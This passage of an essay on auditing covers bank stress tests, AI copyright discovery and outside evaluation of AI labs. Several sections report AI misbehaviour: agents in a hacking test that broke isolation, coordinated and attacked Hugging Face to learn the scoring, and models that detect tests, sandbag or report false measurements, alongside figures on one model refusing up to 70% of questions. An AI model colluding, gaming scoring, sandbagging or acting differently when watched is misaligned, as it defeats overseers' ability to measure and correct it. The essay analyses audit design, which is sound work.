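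Now suppose the model is secret, and the bank is considering lending to small businesses. It expects losses of 8%, and the loans would be good for the economy, but it thinks there is a one in four chance that the model will predict losses above 10%, which would mean failing the test. Suppose the loans would earn the bank $40 million and failing would cost it $200 million. The expected cost of failing is then $50 million, which is more than the loans would earn, so the bank doesn't lend.

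The regulator could make the test easier. If raising the limit to 14% cut the chance of failure to 5%, the expected cost would drop to $10 million and the bank would make the loans. But an easier test also lets worse loans through. Leitner and Williams find that even when the regulator can adjust the difficulty, revealing part of the model may be best, for instance if capital shortfalls would not be very costly.

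A company preparing for an audit of its document search has a similar choice. If it knows that the auditor will test only emails, it can neglect everything else. If it doesn't know what counts as a pass, it may hand over many irrelevant documents to be safe. Random sampling largely avoids both problems, because the company can know the standard and the method in advance without knowing which documents will be selected. The Federal Reserve can't use this approach because there are too few recessions to sample from.

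There is some evidence that banks game stress tests. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to be in charge of bank supervision, gives an example in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have given little real protection, since renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as the economy got worse. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. The full models were still secret when this happened, so secrecy limits gaming but doesn't prevent it.

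### The Federal Reserve opens its models

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models only broadly. From 2019 it revealed more about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains. Banking groups sued in December 2024 to get the rest. The two sides paused the case in May 2025, after the Federal Reserve agreed to full disclosure, according to Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

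In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and to invite public comments every year on the hypothetical recession used in the tests and on any important change to the models. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that "[r]egulated firms should be subject to clearly articulated and transparent rules", according to RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025). Another governor, Christopher Waller, expected the comments to improve the models.

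In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) gives ten reasons for voting against the proposal. The most important for auditing is that the comments will push towards leniency, because banks will object where a model is too harsh and keep quiet where it is too lenient. In Milgrom and Roberts's terms, nobody with the evidence needed to correct excessive leniency has a motive to do so. Anyone may comment, but few outsiders have the banks' data or can afford to analyse it.

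Barr also feared that banks would neglect their own risk models and crowd into assets that the official models rated favorably, leaving them all exposed to the same error. He complained that the proposal contained an admission that gaming would increase but no estimate of how much. He also pointed out that publication is irreversible, because banks would still know a model after it was withdrawn.

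The proposal came with changes to the models. By Barr's account, the changes to three of them would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the proposal, changes to a fourth model, which projects revenue, would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He would rather stop using the test to set capital requirements and raise the requirements separately. Banks would then have less to gain by gaming the test, and the legal argument for publishing the models would no longer apply.

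While it considered the comments, the Federal Reserve mostly kept its 2025 models for the 2026 stress test and left capital requirements unchanged until 2027. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital in the test.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. Barr voted against. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the final rules are close to the 2025 proposal. From 2028, a bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing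 the overall level. Banking groups said that public comment had made the test more accurate, while Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, called it an increasingly hollow exercise.

It is too early to tell who is right, because the 2027 test will be the first to use models that take the comments into account. Researchers could test Barr's claim about gaming by checking whether banks gradually acquire more of the assets whose risks the published models underestimate.

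### Effective challenge from inside the bank

US regulators also want banks to check the models they build for themselves, for example to decide who gets a loan. Guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", which it defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on three things:

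- **Incentives:** the critics should be separate from the people who built the model, and the bank's pay and culture should support them.
- **Competence:** they need the technical skill to criticise it.
- **Influence:** they need enough authority and backing from senior managers for the bank to act on what they find.

An internal critic understands the business and has the full access that short sellers and most litigants lack, but she works for the bank, and her colleagues may want a quick approval. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on a set of trades after adopting a new risk model that roughly halved the measured risk. The measured risk fell partly because a spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank's own investigation found that the internal reviewers were pressured to approve the model and may have been more willing to overlook its flaws as a result.

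In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and calls for critics with expertise, independence and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The definition now lists independence instead of incentives and no longer mentions pay, though the guidance still includes conflicts of interest between a model's developers and its validators among the things to manage. It also says that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That is true but incomplete, because the JPMorgan case suggests that reviewers are less rigorous when the people waiting for the model can put pressure on them.

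The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. Its principles apply to other AI models, so they would cover an ordinary classifier that scores loan applications but not a language model doing the same job. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask the public for information about the excluded systems.

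Banks that buy a model from a supplier may not receive its code, data or methods. The guidance still expects them to understand how the supplier designed it, what data went into it and how well it performs. A bank's internal critics can test the model's results, but whatever their authority there, they can't correct a training choice that the supplier won't show them.

### What finance has that AI training may lack

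A short seller can profit from finding a fault in a company because the company's shares have a market price. The former employee's company may be listed too, but a slanted document classifier would barely affect its share price, so traders have no reason to look for one. Even an AI developer's share price depends on sales, interest rates and much else besides how it trained its models. A court or regulator could offer a reward for reporting faults, like the one for exposing healthcare fraud, but someone would have to decide which reported faults were real.

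A customer could ask an AI supplier for an enforceable warranty that it left certain records out of the training data, or that it tested the model on documents that weren't used to train it, because somebody can check those facts later. A promise that a model is "fair" would be much harder to enforce. A warranty also normally protects only the buyer, not a job applicant whom the model rejects. In a lawsuit, a company could similarly certify which mailboxes it had searched and agree to repeat the search at its own expense if the certificate turned out to be false.

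The independent accountant can settle a dispute over obsolete stock because both sides start from accounts that follow common rules and that an outside auditor has often already checked. Nothing comparable exists for training records. One developer may log every discarded run and every change to the labels, while another keeps only the final model. An opponent may have to spend most of her time and money finding out what the developer did before she can argue whether it was right.

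## Litigants, rival laboratories and outside evaluators inside AI companies

Since 2023, authors and newspapers have brought copyright lawsuits against AI companies for copying books and articles to train language models, and some of their lawyers have examined the training data, which few other outsiders get to see. Rival developers and outside evaluators have tested these companies' models, but only by agreement. The rivals have a commercial reason to find faults, while the evaluators should have no stake in the result.

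### Training data in a locked room

In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on how the authors' lawyers could inspect its training data. The lawyers had to work in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, using a computer with no internet connection and without recording devices. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them.

The New York Times and the Daily News, which were suing OpenAI in New York, searched for their articles on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results on one machine, after the lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, which the newspapers needed to show where their articles had gone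 into the models, so they had to repeat a week's work.

The newspapers said they had no reason to think anyone erased the results on purpose. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested, and said the drive was only meant for temporary storage. An auditor who works on the audited side's computers can lose her findings through that side's mistake, and a judge may not be able to tell a mistake from sabotage. A court could guard against both by having a third party keep a copy of the auditor's results.

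### The order for 20 million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to know what ChatGPT produces for ordinary users. They had gotten it to reproduce long passages from their articles, but OpenAI said in 2024 that the Times had "hacked" the product, using deceptive prompts and tens of thousands of attempts to get results no normal user would see. Records of real conversations are the obvious way to check whether ordinary users receive such passages.

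The newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search this sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

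OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Even by that estimate, nearly 2,000 could be relevant. If OpenAI had picked them out, the newspapers would have had to trust its search terms, much as a requesting party has to trust a company that validates its own document search.

Users had the most to lose from this order, but they were not parties to the case. Removing names from a conversation doesn't remove what someone wrote about an illness or a divorce. To protect their privacy, Wang relied on removing identifying details and on a protective order that limits who can read the conversations. In May 2025 she had also ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, a duty that ended in September.

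### What discovery showed about pirated books

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the most damaging evidence came from employees' messages rather than the training data. Documents made public in early 2025 showed Meta's staff discussing downloads from LibGen, a large collection of pirated books. One engineer wrote that downloading them on a company laptop "doesn't feel right". A memo said the team had received approval after taking the question to "MZ", apparently Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

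Meta asked the court to keep much of this secret. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business information from competitors. But in June 2025 he ruled that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. He said the authors had made the wrong arguments and had failed to gather evidence for the right one, which was that the models would harm the market for their books. The authors could still pursue their claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

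The writers who sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* got much further. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

The seven million copies were reduced to 480,000 works, partly because many were duplicates and partly because the claim covered only books with a timely copyright registration. The authors' lawyers had little reason to investigate the rest, and even less to ask whether the data made Anthropic's models biased or easy to misuse. Protective orders also generally stop lawyers from passing on what they happen to notice. The public knows about the seven million copies because Alsup ruled before the parties settled, and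 the number might still be under seal if they had settled a few months earlier.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published their results in August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company eased some external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. The testers could question the models but not inspect the training data or weights, so they had much less access than the copyright plaintiffs.

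Anthropic tested for flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual errors. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

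OpenAI and Anthropic could each judge the other's models harshly to win its customers. But each knew that the other was about to publish a report on it too, and both would suffer if the public lost confidence in AI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than one of the Claude models. This is Anthropic's most believable finding because it went against the company's interest. Its criticism of GPT-4o is harder to assess, because Anthropic had chosen the tests and had more practice at making its own models do well on similar ones.

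Rivals can still find things that a company's own staff would miss. Anthropic pointed out that one research team can't explore all the possible test scenarios. This is a reason to have more testers, whether or not they are hostile.

Rivals can also withdraw access. Around the beginning of August 2025, shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The two companies don't appear to have published a second round, and the access they promised in September 2026 was for independent evaluators.

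### Evaluators who come by invitation

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company listed the American and British government institutes and three private groups, including the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it has mostly depended on voluntary agreements for access. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them.

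In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late. A dangerous model might cause harm inside the company months earlier, and that risk depends largely on how well the company monitors the model. Developers gave METR broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and they told it how they used and monitored AI internally. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could publish.

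METR got a closer look at OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on the agents, which should have been isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

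OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit. When the investigators raised questions about how it had assembled the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. This corrected at least one misunderstanding. Until the last visit, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plan, but it was the name of an agent. Its successor, which used the same name, had directed much of the other agents' work.

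The invitation came with limits:

- **Scope:** OpenAI chose the dates. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its own investigation and repairs.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the public one could quote only 30.
- **Openness about the limits:** METR could describe the main terms and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. It reported that this had not happened.

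METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, it says that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An unpaid evaluator can therefore still have a reason to go easy on a company that controls its future access.

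A litigant's expert has less to fear, since a judge can order the company to let her in. But she would have had to wait for somebody to sue and might then have spent months arguing about access, whereas METR published its report within seven weeks of the attack.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

About a month after METR's report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter about their dismissal on October 8, and the company responded the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both accounts.

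OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what they had done. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also replied in an internal memo.

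Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

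Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send her something company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a policy more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge.

The dismissals may make audits harder, whoever is right. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, the cautious ones will say little. That would be a serious loss, because employees exposed more of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study than any other group except the companies' own management.

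### What the November pilots allow

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his promise on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

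| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and test results, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
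| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and transcripts |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The models' internals |

This comes much closer to an audit of training choices than the tests Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other did. Goodfire is the least like an auditor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

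OpenAI controls access by approving Transluce's staff and deciding on any requests for more material. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The terms also restrict what evaluators can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee will receive the full report. This is a large gap because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

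OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable if publication would help attackers. But it also lets a company announce that a problem is solved on the day the public first hears of it, and nobody outside the company can confirm the fix unless the evaluator tests again.

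Conversations with employees are the most restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

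A clear list may reassure the people on it after the October dismissals, but it also means that an employee who isn't on it can't raise a concern without the company finding out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. The case against Meta suggests such access matters, since much of what the case revealed came from employees' messages.

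OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". That scope might be too narrow for Apollo to reach a conclusion. A litigant in that position could ask a judge to order more access, but Apollo can only ask OpenAI and tell the public if it refuses.

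### Systems that answer auditors differently

An auditor who can only ask an AI system questions learns only how it behaves during the audit. If the system can tell her questions from those of ordinary users, it may behave quite differently with users. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Regulators caught the company after researchers measured emissions on the road.

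Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of real conversations but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90% of an auditor's questions as tests. If the auditor asks 1,000 questions, she will see about two dangerous answers instead of 20, and will estimate a rate of 0.2%. Asking 100,000 questions would make her more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

Nobody has to program a language model to behave differently when it is being tested. It may have learned from its training data what tests look like, and that good behaviour in them earns a reward. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* examined this ability in an older model and found that it would sometimes give auditors false measurements in a test scenario, or deliberately do badly to avoid losing abilities.

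The developer can also learn the test and train the model to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the model's owner wants to hide its weights and data, while the evaluator wants to hide her questions. It finds that people who design secure evaluations rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. Hiding the questions may be particularly hard for an evaluator who works on the developer's own computers, as Transluce will.

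Records of past use avoid much of this problem. The people in the 20 million ChatGPT conversations weren't testing anything for the newspapers, so there was no audit for the model to detect. But those records can't show how a newer model behaves, and a company that expects to hand them over could change what it keeps. An auditor can also disguise her questions as ordinary ones, or check the training history and the model's internals for signs that the model behaves differently when tested.

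### Protecting outsiders without an invitation

Journalists and academics often study AI systems without the company's agreement, and the company can shut them out. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said they had broken its rules against automated data collection and cited users' privacy. The researchers said the company was trying to stop scrutiny.

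In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho argue that audits will do little to hold AI developers accountable unless outsiders like these can take part. They looked at how audits work in finance, environmental regulation and health, and proposed institutions that would make an auditor less dependent on the company she examines:

- **A national system for reporting incidents** would collect reports of harm, so that auditors would know which systems to examine first.
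- **An oversight board** would approve qualified auditors and help them get access, so that the company would not decide who came in.
- **Legal protection** would make it harder for a company to retaliate against researchers who act responsibly.
- **Duties after the audit** would make the company respond to the findings, instead of leaving everything to bad publicity.

The oversight board would address METR's worry most directly. If the board arranged METR's access, METR could write a harsh report without wondering whether OpenAI would invite it back. The board would need its own money and technical staff, and developers would have good reason to lobby it.

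The proposal leaves open whether to admit auditors who work for an opposing party. Rules against conflicts of interest would keep out people who sell favourable audits, but they could also keep out a newspaper's expert or a competitor's engineer, who may have the strongest reason to look for a fault. A board could instead admit opposing auditors if they disclosed their interest and accepted the same secrecy rules as everyone else, and have a neutral evaluator repeat their main tests.
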